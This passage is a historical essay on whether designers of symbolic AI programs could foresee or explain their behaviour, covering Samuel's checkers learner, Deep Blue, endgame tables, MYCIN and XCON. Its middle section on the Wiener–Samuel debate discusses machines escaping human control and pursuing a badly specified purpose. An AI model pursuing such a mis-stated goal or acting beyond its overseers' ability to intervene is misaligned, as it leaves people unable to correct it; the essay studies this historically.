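*N* is the number of times the program has used the term, rounded down to a power of two and kept between 16 and 256. After 40 uses, *N* is 32. A term with a *C* of 0.40 that had pushed the score up rises to 0.40 + 0.60/32, or about 0.42. A term with a *C* of 0.10 that had pulled the score down falls to 0.10 − 1.10/32, or about 0.07. The program doubled these changes if the balance of pieces had shifted and quadrupled them if the game was almost certainly decided. It ignored very small deltas.

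The program set each term's weight from its correlation, and the weights rose much more steeply than the correlations. In a list Samuel published after 42 games, a correlation of 0.10 gave a weight of 2⁴, or 16, and a correlation of 0.40 gave a weight of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the term's sign. After each move, it put a mark against the term with the lowest correlation, and it moved a term with eight marks to the bottom of the reserve list.

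### The sign that Samuel had to fix

Alpha's corrections were meant to make each score agree with later scores, but a useless formula can do this perfectly. Samuel's example was a formula that counts the squares on the board. The count never changes, so delta would always be zero and Alpha would have nothing to correct. The fixed piece term prevented this, because the balance of pieces changes and affects who wins.

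Its sign mattered even more, because reversing it would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Samuel therefore regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. Anyone who knew the sign could predict the program's goal without knowing any of the learned weights.

### Two series of 28 games

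In the first series Alpha began with an arbitrary choice of 16 terms, all equally weighted.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | better than average |

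Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. The score is a poor measure of its skill, because Beta copied Alpha's weights after losing and so became a stronger opponent. Alpha lost five of the last seven games, when the program was playing its best checkers.

At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some time, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Anyone could read the list after any game, but a reader who concluded that the top term was the key to good checkers would soon have had to revise that conclusion.

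Samuel could identify several causes of this instability. When its opponent played badly, Alpha had raised the weights of terms that deserved no credit, so he made the corrections for a positive delta more cautious. The program had introduced new terms too often and let them dominate on too little evidence, so he brought them in every 32 moves instead of every 8. Alpha had credited positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier ones that prepared it, so he extended the comparison further back when delta was small. He also changed the program so that Beta took over Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

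In the second series Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. The two results are not strictly comparable, partly because an error in the human-written part of the program stopped Beta from receiving Alpha's weights for some of the games.

### Reading the weights

The list from the second series, after 42 games, is the best evidence of how readable the program was. Five of its twelve leading terms appear below.

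| Term | Weight | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| a combination of mobility and center control | −2¹⁸ | 84 |
| kings on central squares | +2¹⁶ | 127 |
| men advanced up the board | −2⁸ | 739 |
| two key squares of the back row guarded | −2⁶ | 6 |
| threats to capture | +2⁵ | 442 |

A checkers player can make sense of much of this and object to the rest. The minus sign on guarding the back row looks wrong. Jonathan Schaeffer of the Chinook team calls keeping men there one of the game's most important principles, in a passage that the University of Alberta quotes. The sign might be wrong because the program had little evidence for it. The last column shows that the program had corrected this weight only six times.

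The weights also differed so much in size that the list worked almost as an order of priority. If every term differed by one point between the two sides, the first would outweigh the other eleven combined, by 262,144 to about 93,000. But four of the five largest weights in the full list belonged to combinations of features, which are harder to describe than kings on central squares. The terms also overlapped, so no weight could be interpreted on its own.

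The program's later weights were easier to believe. By 1967 Samuel was training it on recorded games between masters, and it learned separate weights for six phases of the game. He published a set based on roughly 150,000 moves, in which the weight for controlling the back row rises from 0.33 in the opening to 0.81 in the fifth phase. A person could check that increase against a checkers manual.

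The program needed only 8 to 10 hours of machine time to learn to play checkers better than Samuel. Samuel could still read the weights, because he had named the features and the program had only set how much each one mattered. He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener soon disagreed about what such a result meant for human control of machines.

### Signature tables

When a program adds up weighted terms, a feature's weight stays the same whatever else is on the board. Samuel came to regard this as one of the program's most glaring defects. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a remedy, which Samuel developed into *signature tables*.

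A signature table covers a small group of features and has an entry for every combination of their values. In Griffith's version, each feature was +1 if the side was ahead in it, −1 if it was behind and 0 if the sides were level, so five features have 3⁵, or 243, combinations. One combination might be "ahead in guarding the back row, behind in the center, level in the other three". Each combination has its own value, which need not be the sum of five separate values.

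The program filled the tables from master games. When the master had *n* alternatives to the move played, the combination produced by that move gained *n* points in column A, and the combination produced by each alternative gained one point in column D. The value of a combination was (A − D)/(A + D), so 24 points in A and 8 in D gave a value of 0.5.

The version that Samuel tested most fully had 27 features in nine groups of three. A table for each group gave the group one of five grades. Three further tables combined the nine grades, and a last table combined the results into a score. Together, the tables had 1,663 entries for each phase of the game, whereas the old formula needed only 27 weights.

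Samuel compared the two methods on the same master moves, with almost no search. After more than 170,000 moves, the program using the tables rated about 74 percent of the alternatives below the master's move. With the formula, the figure had leveled off at about 63 percent. Samuel reported these results as 0.48 and 0.26, on a scale where 1 meant that the program rated every alternative below the master's move and 0 meant that it rated half of them below.

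The tables were harder to read because no feature had its own weight any longer. About twenty different combinations could lead to the same grade from one of the first tables, and nobody had given these grades a meaning. A person could still work out any score by hand with 13 look-ups, so the tables were simulatable in Lipton's sense. Samuel hoped that the groups would correspond to strategies, and he tried doubling the influence of the groups in which each side was strongest. The results disappointed him. He thought this was presumably because the groups did not match usable strategies. Some entries were also guesses, because certain combinations had still not occurred after 100,000 positions. The program filled these gaps from related entries, and Samuel called one of the methods it used "very dangerous".

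Both methods learned from the same games and used the same named features, so learning alone cannot explain why the tables were harder to read. The tables let the features interact, and they also contained about 60 times as many numbers. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

### Against strong players

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, though he did not win that title until 1966. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, call him a self-proclaimed master and report that historical accounts describe checkers as having been solved by that win. Nealey won a rematch by mail in 1963, with one win and five draws.

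Samuel knew how his program chose its moves, but he was not a good enough player to judge them. Schaeffer's later analysis of the 1962 game, which the University of Alberta quotes, suggests how little the people involved understood it. The position was a draw until Nealey gave up his last guard on the back row. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row, which would have let Nealey draw. Samuel's published notes call this move a masterstroke that made the win certain, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending. Schaeffer, who could check the moves with Chinook, called it a terrible blunder.

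Samuel also could not always tell how a change to the formula would affect the program's play. After the program played a six-game series against Nealey using 15 terms, a checkers analyst picked out its six worst moves. Samuel replayed those positions with 20 terms and found no improvement. With only 10 terms, two of the moves were distinctly better. He suspected that many weak terms could together override a strong one, but added that the shorter formula might have made worse mistakes elsewhere.

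The program never beat the best players. Samuel reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, beat it in four games by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game at the board. The University of Alberta instead records that in 1966 the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), a draft epilogue to his two papers, Samuel wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized". Without seeing the tables, even players below master level learned from the program's play where it would fail, and they steered it into positions that it played very badly.

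### What the experts could not tell him

Samuel had to supply the features himself because he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them. This kept the weights readable but limited the program to what he could define himself or draw out of masters who struggled to explain their play. In the epilogue, he called it a grievous omission that the program had never learned from an expert's account of their own thinking. It had adjusted all its weights more or less indiscriminately, and he now credited its progress more to "brute speed" than to the quality of the method.

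Samuel proposed asking masters why the moves they rejected were bad, rather than why the move they chose was good. There are more bad moves than good ones, and it is often obvious why they are bad. Masters were also less likely to have a stock answer about them. Samuel suspected that some masters had long forgotten the real reason for a move and remembered the move by an easier but false reason. If so, a master's explanation could be a worse guide to why he chose a move than the list of weights was to why the program chose one.

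## Determinism and predictability: could designers foresee what their programs would do?

Samuel lost at checkers to a program he had written. This should surprise anyone who thinks a program's makers must know what it will do. That belief rests on an argument with four premises.

1. A program is deterministic, so the same state and the same input always lead to the same output.
2. The people who wrote the program know its rules.
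3. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate the output for any input.
4. Anyone who can calculate the output can foresee it.

The argument from determinism is that people who write a program can foresee what it will do because the program is deterministic. If this argument fails for symbolic programs, then people never had that foresight, and the later move to neural networks cannot have taken it away.

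### The same position, the same move

Shannon's chess machine would always have made the same move in the same position, which he considered a fault. An opponent who had beaten it once, perhaps because it chose badly in a single position, could win every time by repeating the same moves. Shannon proposed that the machine choose at random whenever two or more moves had nearly equal scores.

The opponent in this example can predict the machine's moves without knowing its formula, but only in positions that have come up before. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) describes a small program of his that shows how little determinism helps an observer predict responses to new inputs. The program used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to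 learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried.

Deep Blue, the most famous symbolic program, was not deterministic. In a 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the journalist John Horgan asked its designers whether it always made the same move in a given position. Hsu answered that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently the second time, because many processors were searching in parallel. Small differences in timing can change which processor finishes first, and so which results guide the rest of the search. Shannon had wanted to add chance deliberately, but in Deep Blue it was a side effect of using parallel search for speed. This made little difference to how well the designers could foresee its moves, because they could not have calculated the moves of a deterministic Deep Blue either.

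### Calculating and foreseeing

Shannon wrote that the designer of a chess program can calculate its move in any position, and so can "in a sense" play as well as the program. But he added that the calculation would take far too long in practice, and that if the designer and the machine had equal time, the machine might well play better.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Horgan that the computer might search some 20 billion moves before making a single one. A person who checked one move every second, without sleeping, would need over 600 years to find out what Deep Blue was going to play.

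Turing answered an objection that he traced to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People who repeat this usually say that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing noted that the word "only" is not in her sentence.

One version of the objection holds that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated what they would do, or had calculated it hastily. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget he had done so, and then be surprised by the result. He blamed the objection on mistakenly assuming that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact, an error he thought especially common among mathematicians and philosophers.

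Turing expected critics to say that such surprises are no credit to the machine. His own example rather invites this reply, since he was surprised because he had been careless. But the reply is about whether the machine is original. A designer who forgets an assumption has still failed to foresee the result, whoever deserves the credit for it.

### Knowing the rules

Several people doubted the second premise early on, although it looks the safest. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), titled a chapter of his 1976 book "Incomprehensible Programs". Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, summarizes his argument that a programmer can get a program to perform a task by trial and error without thoroughly understanding how it does so. This can happen even if the machine does not learn. Slate and Atkin were in a similar position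 in 1973, when they replaced their old selection rules because they could hardly maintain them.

Learning adds another difficulty. Turing noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules change and yet they ought to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. His answer was that only lesser rules change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while ordinary laws come and go. In Samuel's checkers program, the procedure for correcting weights stayed fixed while the weights changed. Samuel knew the procedure completely, but he had to print out the weights to see what they were.

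Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behavior to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though Turing said even that takes a struggle. He had little experience with learning machines. He had taught a simple "child machine" a few things by reward and punishment, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

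Others soon treated this ignorance as a strength. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, reports that Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that a program might make good decisions even if its programmer did not adequately understand them. The statistician I. J. Good suggested defining a machine's *judgement* as a decision whose logic its designers and programmers do not fully understand.

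In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good recalled a cliché from early computing conferences, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing by the early 1960s. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. If *OA* and *OB* are the equal sides, triangle *AOB* is congruent to triangle *BOA*, so the angles at *A* and *B* are equal. Good considered some proofs of this kind better than the ones the programmers would have thought of.

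### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The fullest debate about foresight took place in *Science* in 1960, with Samuel's checkers program as the main example. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought people who believed this also believed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

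Wiener conceded that people might "sooner or later" be able to understand the behavior of any machine they could build. But the understanding may come years after the machine has finished its task, too late to prevent harm. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work and the driver knows how to use them. Wiener compared the problem to a nervous disorder in which the muscles are sound but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient falls over. To stop a machine in time, people need information about what it is doing as well as the power to stop it.

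In Wiener's view, learning made this worse. A machine with a fixed formula soon seems rigid to its opponents, who can use the same trick against it repeatedly, but the trick stops working if the machine adjusts its formula based on past games. Wiener wrote that the checkers programs, which could beat their programmer after a day or so of practice, therefore escaped from his "completely effective control". They showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave to different features.

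Wiener's last point was that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before anyone noticed. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

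Samuel replied in September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

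Samuel's reply to Wiener allowed one possible exception, the randomly connected neural nets that he had decided not to use for checkers. He thought that nobody would know a trained net's internal connections, and that its exact behavior would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. The nets of 1960 were too small to be a threat, but he thought practical ones, if they ever appeared, would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had been able to give them. He considered his own checkers program, the best-known learning program of the day, safe, and people now make roughly the same distinction between such programs and neural nets.

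Wiener answered a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.* He granted that "in one sense" the designer had built in all of the program's unexpected intelligence, but said the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have beaten his own program easily, but for a time it beat him rather consistently.

This is a good argument, but it proves less about learning than Wiener suggested. Shannon had already said that a chess machine that learned nothing would also beat its designer if both had equal time. Samuel's defeats show that he could not foresee his program's moves, but the search alone could explain that.

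### Where they really disagreed

Much of the exchange consists of claims that can both be true.

| Question | Wiener | Samuel | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people put in everything that comes out? | in one sense, yes | yes, barring malfunctions | hardly any |
| Did they foresee what would come out? | not all of it | his claim is about origin, not foresight | none |
| Where does a machine's purpose come from? | from people, who may state it badly | from the programmer | none |
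| Do people keep effective control of a machine that learns? | not completely | it can do nothing without instructions | yes |
| Does a machine learn as a person does? | in checkers, the same in principle | people have a will and machines do not | yes |

Wiener's worry about purpose depends on Samuel's premise. The bottle factory is dangerous because it does exactly what its owner asked for. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program would have learned to lose its pieces if he had given the piece term the wrong sign. Subsidiary intentions can surprise people in the same way, since the programmer writes the rules for deriving them but may never work out what those rules will produce.

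Samuel and Wiener were each right about control, but for different kinds of machine. Samuel could pause his checkers program after any move, read its weights and change how it learned, and he did so repeatedly. Wiener was worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene in this way. The checkers program is weak evidence about those machines, because a move that Samuel had not expected did no harm.

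Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his position much. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper by Wiener, described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. He also complained that people who shared Wiener's view blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener might not have objected to that description, since in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he said the danger lay in "intellectual laziness", because people were too impressed by the word "machine" to find out what machines could and could not do.

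### Deep Blue: the result without the moves

Deep Blue's designers could not foresee its moves, but they had a fair idea of how well it would play. Three weeks after Kasparov won the 1996 match by 4 points to 2, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan that they had aimed for a rating of about 2,800, which was Kasparov's level. Under the usual rating formula, Deep Blue's score against an opponent rated 2,800 amounts to a performance of about 2,680. That is reasonably close to the target, though six games are very few to judge by.

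They were less sure about the match itself. Campbell had expected Deep Blue to be as good as Kasparov, but their strengths were so different that he could not tell how they would match up. Some people predicted that Kasparov would win all six games, and others that the computer would win easily. In the fifth game, Kasparov offered a draw at move 23, when the team saw no sign that either side was ahead. The team refused, and Deep Blue lost the game.

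When asked about some of Deep Blue's moves, its designers could explain little. The computer printed only the main line of its search, and Tan said that it was hard even to record 20 billion positions, let alone look at them. The designers also weren't strong enough at chess to have found the moves themselves. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, said that any cheap commercial program could thrash him. In their later paper, *Deep Blue* (2001), the designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the 1997 victory to factors such as the search chip, parallel processing and a complex evaluation function. These factors explain why the machine played well in general, but not why it played a particular move.

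*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that to build a chess player stronger than themselves, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves. If they had typed in the move they thought best for every position, the program would have played no better than they did. They could still be justifiably confident that its moves would lead towards positions that count as wins under the rules of chess. The paper concludes that the makers of more general AI systems would likewise have to judge the systems by their goals, since nobody could check every action in advance.

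Chess makes this kind of confidence unusually easy to get, because the rules never change, the team could test the machine in as many practice games as they liked, and there is no doubt about who has won. Wiener had stressed this last condition, and contrasted it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win such a game, because winning has no fixed meaning. In the bottle factory example, a forecast of very high output would have been correct but would not have saved the owner.

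### Endgame tables and the human window

Wiener thought perfect play should be easier to understand than merely good play. Once people have a complete theory of a game, he wrote, the game becomes trivial. This is true of Nim, in which two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. In the complete theory, which Shannon gives, a player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise that player can win.

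Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 matches.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle count is odd, so the player about to move should take two matches from the first pile. This leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every count even. Anyone can learn this rule in a few minutes, play perfectly and explain why each move is right.

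Some chess endings are nearly as simple. Shannon mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play king and rook against king. It followed explicit rules and forced checkmate however its opponent played.

For harder endings nobody knew such rules, but computers could produce complete endgame tables, like those Chinook later used for checkers. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, made a table for king and queen against king and rook. Chess books treated this ending as a routine win for the queen, and the table showed that the queen could always win within 31 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against a computer that used the table to defend, and failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. The computer kept moving its rook away from its king, which the books advised against. Browne studied the ending, tried again and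 won on the fiftieth move.

In 1983 Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops nearly always win, although winning the knight can take 66 moves. Experts had believed since 1851 that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a certain fortress. John Roycroft, a leading British authority on endgames, studied this ending with the table's answers available and still did not master it.

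These tables satisfy all four premises of the argument about foresight. They are deterministic, people wrote the short program that computes them, and anyone can look up the right move instantly. People can foresee every move and result, but the tables don't contain a reason that a chess player could learn and apply to the next position.

Donald Michie, who took part in the work with Roycroft, attributed the difficulty to the limits of the human brain. People can remember only so much and calculate only slowly, so they can use a method only if it needs neither too much memory nor too much calculation. Michie called the range between these limits the *human window*. The rule for Nim is inside it. An endgame table is outside because nobody could memorize it, and a deep search like Deep Blue's is outside because nobody could carry it out. Michie wanted programmers to keep their systems inside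 the window even if the systems became less efficient, because he feared that the operators of a power station, for example, would otherwise be unable to tell when the machine was wrong.

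## Hand-written rules and the explanations they gave

Michie's wish for programs that stay inside the human window looked realistic at least for expert systems, which needed neither giant tables nor searches through billions of positions. Each rule was a sentence or two that a specialist could read and dispute, and some of the programs answered questions about how they had reached a conclusion. If people ever understood symbolic AI in the way the common argument assumes, they should have understood these programs.

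### From symbols to stores of knowledge

Newell and Simon made a bold general claim for symbolic AI in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that combines symbols (physical patterns that can stand for things) into expressions, and creates, copies, changes and erases those expressions. Any ordinary computer qualifies. Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to act intelligently. They offered this as a claim that evidence could refute.

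The hypothesis does not specify what the symbols should be about. Newell and Simon's early programs relied mainly on general search methods, while a group around Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford University relied on large amounts of knowledge about one narrow subject. Feigenbaum called putting an expert's knowledge into a program *knowledge engineering*, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces to Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering". In *Foreword*, which introduces the Stanford group's book about its medical program MYCIN, Newell calls the program the granddaddy of expert systems, but adds that the group itself would give that title to DENDRAL, its earlier program for identifying chemical structures.

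### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Work on MYCIN began in 1972. The program advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing a serious infection and which drugs to prescribe, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one of its rules, which in slightly simpler words is:

IF the organism is gram-negative AND its shape is round, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

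"Gram-negative" is one of the two main results of a standard dye test. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. Certainty factors run from −1, for certainly false, to 1, for certainly true. When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the lowest of their certainties by the rule's factor.

The program worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism. It collected the rules that could settle the goal, turned their conditions into new goals, and asked the doctor for facts that it had no rules to work out. In one consultation the organism was gram-negative but rod-shaped, so the *Neisseria* rule did not apply. Three other rules formed a chain:

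1. Rule 027 concluded, with certainty 0.8, that the organism was facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
2. Under Rule 037, a gram-negative, facultative rod that the patient did not catch in a hospital probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut (0.8).
3. Under Rule 003, if the blood sample came from a sterile source and the organism shares certain properties with a member of that family, it is probably that member (0.9).

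If the doctor confirms that the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital, and the other facts the doctor has entered are certain, the weakest condition of Rule 037 has the 0.8 certainty from the first step. The certainty that the organism belongs to the family is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's fifteenth question to the doctor was about the hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, listed the three conditions of Rule 037 it had already established, and showed what would follow if the fourth held. Typing WHY again displayed Rule 003 and the larger goal of identifying the organism. The doctor could also type HOW and the number of any condition to see how MYCIN had established it. MYCIN cited Rule 027 for the organism's use of oxygen, and for the dye test it replied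 that the doctor had supplied the result in answer to question 11.

The program could do this because it recorded each consultation as a tree that linked every goal to the rules it had tried, and every rule to the further goals its conditions raised; WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language.

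Explanations based on hand-written rules described the computation that had taken place. If MYCIN cited Rule 027 for a conclusion, the program had used that rule to reach it. This is not true of readable rules that only approximate a trained network.

### MYCIN against the doctors

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested whether MYCIN's conclusions were good. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer.

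| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

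The five specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. That lead is far too small to show that the program was better, but the result is good evidence that it could match specialists on cases like these. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

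The test covered only ten cases, and it used summaries that people had prepared from completed records, which is easier than assessing a patient directly. MYCIN's designers had intended to try the system on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon got stuck on one of the simplest rules in his printout, which he had labeled "What Mycin Knows". The rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

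MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children because the drug binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program did not contain this reason, so it could only cite the rule. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, since a child with black teeth is better off than a child who dies of the infection.

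Clancey found the limits of MYCIN's explanations when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected the explanation facility to do most of the teaching, but it helped students surprisingly little. The WHY command showed which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded, but it didn't explain why the conclusion followed from the fact.

Other omissions were harder to notice. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but it looked like any other piece of medical evidence. MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order of its questions. The certainty factors were also ambiguous. In rules about causes, the number generally combined the likelihood of a disease with the danger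 of overlooking it. Although a person had chosen each number, a reader could not tell what it meant from the number alone, any more than they could with the 0.2 in the trained ice sign.

The missing knowledge could be recovered. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholics was that organisms from the mouth can get into their lungs and that their resistance is low. He also helped to reorganize the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. The reorganization took many hours, because the people who had written the rules had to help untangle them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that other people had found the rules difficult to modify. Clancey later concluded that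 no program is a "glass box" in itself, because whether people can see into it also depends on what they know and how they work.

### Outside the intended domain

The missing reasons mattered most when a case was unusual. Clancey's example is a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which people normally caught by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. When it appeared among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been there, a doctor could work out that unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. MYCIN had no model of how the disease spread, so it could not have reasoned this way.

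John McCarthy gave a more alarming example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of fluid loss first. A doctor would know this, and MYCIN's designers had never meant it to treat cholera. But nothing in its output would warn a user that the case lay outside its competence, and the WHY and HOW commands would work as usual.

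### The rules of XCON

MYCIN was never used outside the laboratory, but XCON, also called R1, went into daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began it in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers could order a computer in many combinations of parts. XCON checked that an order was complete, added missing parts and worked out how the parts should fit together. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that DEC had already failed to do this with a conventional program. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year.

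The early rule counts below come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, and the last from Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| end of 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or some 60 a week, mostly because DEC's products changed. According to Wright (1993), the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier.

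A programmer could not predict when a rule would take effect just by reading it. If the conditions of several rules held at once, the software that ran them chose one by general criteria, such as how specific each rule was. Adding a new rule could therefore keep an old, unchanged rule from being chosen. The number of possible clashes also grew faster than the number of rules, since 250 rules form about 31,000 pairs and 6,200 rules form over 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer has to know which ones do.

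### Programs that nobody understands any longer

Weizenbaum had described such programs in 1976, before XCON existed. In his chapter on incomprehensible programs, he argued that large systems grow as a patchwork of many programmers' work, and that the early contributors have often left by the time the system matters. He expected organizations to base decisions on rules that nobody knew explicitly any more, and to be unable to change those rules because any substantial alteration might break the whole system beyond repair. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, Rosenberg (1980) linked the problem to trust, since people who cannot understand a system they depend on have to take its results on faith.

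XCON only partly fits this description. DEC's staff changed thousands of its rules every year, but this required a permanent group of specialists and eventually a new language.

Weizenbaum made an exception for programs that rest on a sound theory, because people can find a fault in such a program by comparing its behavior with the theory. MYCIN fit this exception only partly, since medical theory supported many of its rules but was missing from the program. Clancey could repair the tetracycline rule's explanation by consulting a doctor or a textbook. Many of XCON's rules recorded how particular parts had to go together, and there was no general theory to consult.

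### The defenders' reply

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's designers admit many of these faults, including that their rules did not distinguish causes from definitions, statistical correlations or even chance associations. But they also argue that the simplicity of the rules was a large part of the program's success. Specialists could understand or modify one piece of knowledge without reprogramming the rest, and people who asked for advice could generally follow the reasoning.

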